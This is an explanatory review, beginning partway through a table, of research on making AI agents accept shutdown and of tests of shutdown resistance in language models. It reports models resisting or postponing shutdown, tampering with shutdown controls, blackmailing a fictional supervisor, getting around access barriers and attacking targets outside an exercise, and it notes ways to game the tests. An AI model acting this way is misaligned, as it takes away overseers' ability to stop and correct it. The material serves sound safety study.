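| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The agents still leaned towards one length. If they had behaved alike on every board, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean that they chose one length about 79% of the time and the other about 21%.

The higher usefulness surprised the researchers, because the agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the new agents from memorising those boards. That may be so, but the new agents could also have scored higher without being more skilful, by choosing more short runs, which are probably easier to play perfectly.

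### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of such boards, each with five multiple-choice answers. On 1,000 new descriptions, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never a worse option. A copy trained on the ordinary reward chose the best long run every time.

They then gave both models 100 prompts that each offered a chance to influence a human overseer, which would raise the expected reward but reduce oversight. The model trained with the ordinary reward took the chance 91% of the time, and the other model took it 47% of the time. This is a large drop, but a model that had merely learned to choose at random would also be near 50%.

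A later post by the same team, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 2,048 prompts about a wider range of tasks. In 500 test prompts, the model could make an early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score at every run length. An ordinary maximiser would accept, because a longer run was worth more overall. After training, Qwen's average probability of accepting fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Random choice doesn't explain the drop, because it would have moved Llama's probability up towards 0.5.

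How safe these models are depends on how people set them to choose answers. Influencing the shutdown was Qwen's most likely answer on 59% of the prompts before training and 0.6% afterwards, and for Llama the share fell from 53% to zero. A trained model that always gives its most likely answer would therefore almost never tamper. But language models often pick answers at random according to their probabilities. With a 0.30 probability of tampering each time, a model with ten independent chances would tamper at least once 97% of the time.

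The team also tried prompts in which tampering was free or brought a benefit at every length. As the theory predicts, Qwen was close to indifferent when tampering was free and favoured it when it brought a benefit. Llama tended to avoid influencing the shutdown even when doing so would have brought a benefit. The same training gave the two models different rules. People who want an off switch may prefer Llama's rule, but it isn't the one the reward was designed to teach.

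Another gap is that nothing in the agent's preferences requires any helpers it creates to accept shutdown. The team concedes that an agent with these preferences would create helpers if they were useful enough. If it copied itself, the copies would have the same preferences. It also wouldn't give up anything to hide the helpers to delay a shutdown, so people would probably notice them. These are reasons for hope, but they fall short of the fourth condition for a corrigible agent.

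### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's other objection is that making agents safe in this way worsens their performance. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 99. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 99, while a neutral one chooses each run half the time and collects 50 on average. The loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins.

He compares the neutral agent to somebody who refuses to pay taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that keeping the money makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best for each length and ignores that it could choose the better length.

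Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score doesn't measure usefulness in the everyday sense. To collect the most coins overall, an agent would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they are trying to remove. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful outside such games, because they treat the chance of an early stop as given and plan sensibly around it, as someone who can't change their life expectancy would. The team has yet to test this.

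By leaving the button alone, the warehouse robot expects 70 fewer points than it could have had. This loss is intended, because the supervisor wanted to be able to take those points away. But if the designers count a flat battery as a shutdown, the robot also won't give up 10 points to visit the charger at noon, although everybody would like it to. To avoid this, the designers would have to define the length of a run so that it depends on the button and not on the battery, and they could get that definition wrong.

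### Putting obedience first

Another way to keep a task from outweighing an order is to rank the order above the task. Benavoli and colleagues first consider adding a bonus for obeying to the value of the tasks. The robot must get the bonus only when it has been ordered to shut down, or it would switch itself off whenever its tasks were worth less than the bonus. Even then, enough tasks can outweigh any fixed bonus. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 30, the robot obeys when it has three tasks left (90) and carries on when it has four (120). With a bonus of 1,000, it still carries on when it has 34 or more tasks left.

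Ordinary numbers have the *Archimedean* property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount will exceed any other amount. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by giving each option two numbers. The first shows whether the robot obeys, and the second is the value of its tasks. The robot compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break a tie. When someone orders the robot to stop, stopping scores (1, 0) and carrying on scores (0, 120), so it stops, and it would still stop if the tasks were worth a million. When nobody has given an order, the first numbers are equal and the robot does its job. Developers could rank a language model's instructions the same way, with the system prompt always above the user's requests.

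A strict ranking also causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can spend the morning checking the button's wiring, which raises the chance that it will obey the next order from 99.98% to 99.99%. If it ranks by expected obedience, it will check the wiring every morning and deliver nothing.

The content of the top rank matters too. If the robot scores 1 for not disobeying, it scores the same whether it obeys an order or never receives one. It can then cover the button and deliver parcels all day without lowering its score.

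Nayebi (2025) closes this gap in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which ranks five values instead of two. In order, they are deference to people, keeping their access to the off switch, truthfulness, having little impact on the world, and the task. Nayebi implements the ranking with ordinary numbers by limiting the total for the lower values and giving the higher ones much larger weights. For example, if a day's tasks could never earn more than 99 points, a 100-point bonus for obeying would work as well as a strict ranking. Nayebi also proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation when an agent has learned its values with small errors.

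### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2025), in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, go further and propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier agent, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, that gets a negative reward at every step until it shuts down and zero from then on. That agent shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson would keep the off switch out of the AI's reach and have people press it once the work is done. The warehouse robot would then deliver 400 parcels in order to be switched off.

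Part of their case is that shutdown is easier to specify than human values, which nobody knows how to write down. Anyone can check whether a warehouse robot is off. This advantage shrinks for advanced systems because, as Carey and Everitt point out, their shutdown is much harder to define. The proposal could also serve as an alarm. If the robot became able to reach its own switch, it would turn itself off at once, and its owners would lose a shift of work but learn what it can do.

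The main problem, which Thornley's first theorem predicts, is that the robot will try to get its shutdown button pressed, perhaps by running into the shelves. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. At least the harm would end once people pressed the button, which isn't true of a robot that resists shutdown. But an AI that wanted to *stay* off might also act beforehand to prevent people from restarting it.

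### A wrong goal and a wrong line of code

In all three designs, people can still stop the agent even if they specified its task badly, but mistakes in the part that handles shutdown are much more likely to make the stop fail.

| Design | With a wrong task goal | With a reversed sign in the shutdown part |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-length preferences | Won't pay to influence the button | Learns to prefer one length |
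| Strict ranking | Obeys | Disobeys at any price |
| Shutdown-seeking | Does the wrong work, but wants to stop | Wants only to stay on |

A reversed sign is worse in a strict ranking than in a bonus for obeying. A robot that loses 100 points for obeying would still stop if carrying on would lose it more points than that. If obedience ranks above every other goal and its sign is reversed, the robot would defy the order even if that destroyed everything it had been working for. A bad definition of stopping would also take priority over the other goals. If the code counts a robot as stopped when its wheels are still, the robot can count as obeying while its arm keeps swinging. Nayebi's proof about small errors doesn't cover a reversed sign, which is a large error.

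If a coding error reversed the goal of an agent built to seek shutdown, designers would probably notice early, because the agent would do whatever it could to avoid being shut down. It is harder to check what goal an agent learned in training, because it may have come to want to finish the task that always came before shutdown, rather than shutdown itself.

Benavoli and colleagues admit that a preference for shutdown that depends on the order is hard to learn from examples of what people prefer. Cullen and colleagues think that indifference to how long a run lasts should be easier to instil than human values, because the rule is simple and anyone can see a run's length. They plan to test this. If they are wrong, their design would be a poor backstop, since it would fail in the same situations as the goal it is meant to guard against.

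The reward for equal-length preferences can tolerate some mistakes, such as an imprecise estimate of m. If a programmer reversed the sign of the exponent, the formula would multiply the reward by 1.23 for a fifth long run in a row and by 0.81 for a short run instead, so the agent would settle on one length. The error would be easy to notice because neutrality would drop to zero.

A leak of the agent's earlier choices would be harder to notice. The method works only if the agent can't see which lengths it chose before, and Anthropic's training code has let text reach places where its developers didn't want it. With a record of its earlier games, the agent could alternate between long and short runs and earn at least as much as by tossing a coin. It would still choose each length equally often, so the neutrality score calculated from its choices would be perfect. But the record would determine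 each choice, so by Thornley's definition the agent would have a preference about when it shuts down. To find the fault, someone would have to give the agent the same record several times and see whether its choice ever changed.

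## Shutdown tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues trained language models to accept shutdown. Other researchers have tested models that, as far as anyone knows, never had such training, including widely used commercial ones. They usually give a model some work, tell it to stop partway through, and count how often it carries on.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The best-known test comes from the research organisation Palisade. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, fetching each new one by running a command. Partway through, a notice warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

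Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to comply. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction claimed priority over all others.

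Models are supposed to give the system prompt priority over anything the user writes, but Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in Palisade's test were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal side of stopping AI agents, argues that even a firmly worded instruction is only one of the considerations a model weighs.

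### Clearer instructions

Palisade published its first results in 2025, and two Google DeepMind researchers soon tried to explain them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but measured compliance more strictly than Palisade. The model counted as complying only if it asked for the next task immediately after the notice, so saving its work first was scored as a failure.

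| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No warning in advance | 7% |
| You may get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before the task, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shutdown order only after the answers are in | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. A model with no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance could reappear in a larger sample or a modified test. They also tried Palisade's clarified instructions, which worked less well than their own.

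The last row is the best evidence against a wish to survive. Unlike the warehouse robot that blocked its button, a model that has handed in its answers gains nothing by continuing to run, unless it values running for its own sake. But this condition can't rule out a drive to finish tasks, because the robot that learned to halt when its work was done would also comply here every time.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests another cause. Without a warning, 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply included reasoning that the notice might be part of the puzzle. With a warning, there were far fewer failures, but 89% of them included such reasoning. As a share of all runs, failures with such reasoning fell from about 31% to 14%, while failures without it fell from about 62% to under 2%. So the warning removed nearly all the resistance except where the written reasoning raised the possibility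 of a trick. This assumes that the written reasoning is a fair guide to what the model was doing.

A commenter under the post objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, and argued that someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to let people take their pen wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, most players will assume that the announcement is part of the game. That seems a fair account of Gemini's behaviour, given what it wrote, but the follow-up didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

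### Tests on models from 2026

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turned recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut a recording off partway, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding program to check whether the request carried the signature of the model's trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and a collection of real conversations with developers (SWE-chat).

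The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Most models did worse in an earlier round, when they had no way to verify the request. The team also hid stop requests in files that the agent had to read for its work. An outsider could have written these, so stopping was the wrong response. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Carried on, with signature check | Carried on, without it | Stopped by a hidden request |
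|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, a model can obey every stop request, which lets anybody switch it off, or ignore suspicious ones, which means it will sometimes ignore its operator. Some of the resistance in the third column may therefore be reasonable caution. But in 77% of the failures without the check on the two sets of programming tasks, the model kept working without refusing or asking to postpone, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of these failures.

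In 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all tests there, the model carried on even after the program had confirmed the signature. Kimi, for example, verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing, which was a mistake rather than defiance. Carey's robot similarly confused "stop" with "slow down".

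These rates are far below Palisade's, but the tests measure different things, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved. The models in Palisade's tests could interfere with the shutdown itself, while Biyani and colleagues only recorded how a model answered a request.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on more realistic office work. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to finish analyses before its virtual machine shuts down. It can request an extension through an approved tool or take a shortcut by tampering with the shutdown controls. The other tasks offer similar shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget. Across ten models and 1,680 runs, agents took the shortcut 86 times (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases.

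The researchers also changed one condition at a time. Blocking the approved route, so that the agent could complete the task only by taking the forbidden shortcut, raised the violation rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more violations with 210 runs in each condition. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related test, in which a model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A barrier differs from a shutdown order, but both require the model to leave its task unfinished.

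### An unclear order, a conflict or a drive to finish

A model may keep working after a shutdown order for at least three reasons. It may not understand that the order applies or who gave it. It may understand the order but give priority to an instruction to finish the task. Or training may have given it a drive to finish tasks that doesn't depend on its instructions.

Unclear instructions explain much of this behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance rose from 7% to 100% when only the wording changed. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect in a simulated hacking exercise, which OpenAI reports in the Astra card. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not stopping was doubt about the sender (38.6%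 of failures). Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that would have resolved that doubt.

But Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 67% of runs even when an instruction covered the exact conflict it faced, and it's hard to call that instruction unclear. The agents with a blocked route also had a clear rule against the shortcut.

A conflict between instructions fits these cases better. It also fits another result from Biyani and colleagues, who tried six stop requests. In all three sets of tests, models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which leaves nothing to finish. The system prompt result is a problem for at least the simplest form of this explanation. If models just followed the higher-ranking instruction, moving the order to the system prompt should have made them more obedient.

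Under the third explanation, the behaviour is a fault of training. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade's researchers suggested that it could come partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems. If nobody interrupts a model during that training, finishing the task and doing what people want earn the same reward, as the right and wrong goals did in CoinRun. A model that learned to finish regardless of what people want would then be a case of goal misgeneralisation. If developers did interrupt the model and the reward still favoured finishing, the fault would be misspecification. Outsiders can't tell which fault occurred without seeing the training.

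Models explained 12% of their failures on SWE-bench, and about a quarter of those on SWE-chat, by saying that the task came first. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, as one would expect if models care about finishing. But on Terminal-Bench it was highest in the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

These explanations can all be true, because a drive to finish would influence how a model interprets an unclear order. Another commenter under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post similarly suggested that a clear instruction may work only because today's models give instructions more weight than whatever they gain by staying on. The reasoning that leads to resistance would remain, and might outweigh the instruction in a later model with more training on long tasks. One of the researchers replied that he worried much less about a goal that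 a model takes from its prompt than about one that it carries into every conversation, because with the first kind, developers can add a rule that obeying a shutdown comes first.

Both positions are reasonable, and the existing results don't decide between them. Three further tests would help:

1. Ask the model beforehand which instruction should win. If it answers "the shutdown" and then carries on anyway, it understood the order.
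2. Train a model to pursue some kind of work without instructions, then tell it clearly to stop. If it carries on, no conflict in the prompt can be the cause. One of the DeepMind researchers expects that resistance would be stronger in a test like this.
3. Train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but interrupt only one of them during training. If the other copy resists more on unfamiliar work, the training produced the drive.

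Anthropic has come closer to testing for a survival drive. In one experiment, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. Most of the models Anthropic tested still used blackmail without an assigned goal, even when the replacement model had the same priorities, so an unfinished task can't fully explain the behavior in those cases. But the scenario made harmful action the only way to avoid the shutdown, and the models sometimes argued that they were protecting the company. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that such evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers.

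### What follows for catastrophic risk

Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading systems and some situations, and that it can be hard to eliminate. Thorstad accepts this. He rejects the further step, from these tests to the claim that future AI systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe, and gives four reasons:

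- Nothing in Palisade's task could cause serious harm, let alone a catastrophe.
- It is a single study of a single task.
- The trouble lies largely with one model of the thirteen, Grok 4, which people already considered unusually risky.
- Clearer instructions, or a stated reason for the shutdown, removed the behaviour in the DeepMind follow-up.

The first reason is strong and still holds for the later shutdown tests. The second and third are now somewhat weaker, because by October 2026 Biyani and colleagues had found at least a few failures in every model they tested, across many tasks. The low failure rates still support Thorstad's view that widespread resistance is not the norm.

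His fourth reason is slightly overstated. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models about the replacement in addition to giving the clear instruction, which had already brought compliance to 100%, so they never tested whether a reason alone would work. Giving a reason can even backfire. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on SWE-chat, agents resisted 2.4% of the time when a request about a production incident explained why they had to stop, but 0.4% of the time when an overseer ordered an emergency halt without explanation. Models that carried on after the incident request usually doubted that it was genuine.

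Palisade's researchers didn't claim the models they tested were dangerous either. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports their view that current models can't plan well enough on their own to resist shutdown meaningfully. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's refusal has no effect by itself, because a separate program turns the model's output into actions. An operator who controls that program can stop the system whatever the model writes, as the companies did when they paused training in 2026.

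### No test had a faulty AI

None of the operators in these shutdown tests wanted to stop the model because its goal or its code was wrong. Palisade gave no such reason in its notice, and the stated reason in the DeepMind test was a newer model. Biyani and colleagues mentioned an emergency, an incident, a cancelled task or a spent budget in their requests, or gave no reason. The models were doing ordinary work that somebody had asked them to do.

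This limits what operators can learn from the compliance rates about a real fault. A goal from the prompt and an order carry roughly equal weight, since both are instructions. A wrong goal from training might override every instruction, and Biyani and colleagues say that models with such goals may resist more. As they also note, their test measures only what a model does after it receives the order, so a model that talked its operator out of giving the order would get a perfect score.

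A coding error could be easier to detect, depending on where it is. If a reversed sign had rewarded a model for ignoring stop requests throughout its training, the model would probably fail these tests so often that the problem would be obvious. If the error affected only a rare kind of request, 63,000 tests with six standard wordings might never trigger it.

Biyani and colleagues suggest running their test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals. Anthropic already has a similar model, which it trained on 80 environments that were open to cheating. Researchers could order that model to stop mid-task, sometimes giving no reason and sometimes truthfully explaining that its training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. If it stopped more often when told about the fault, that would be evidence that its own reasoning still gave it a reason to accept the order.
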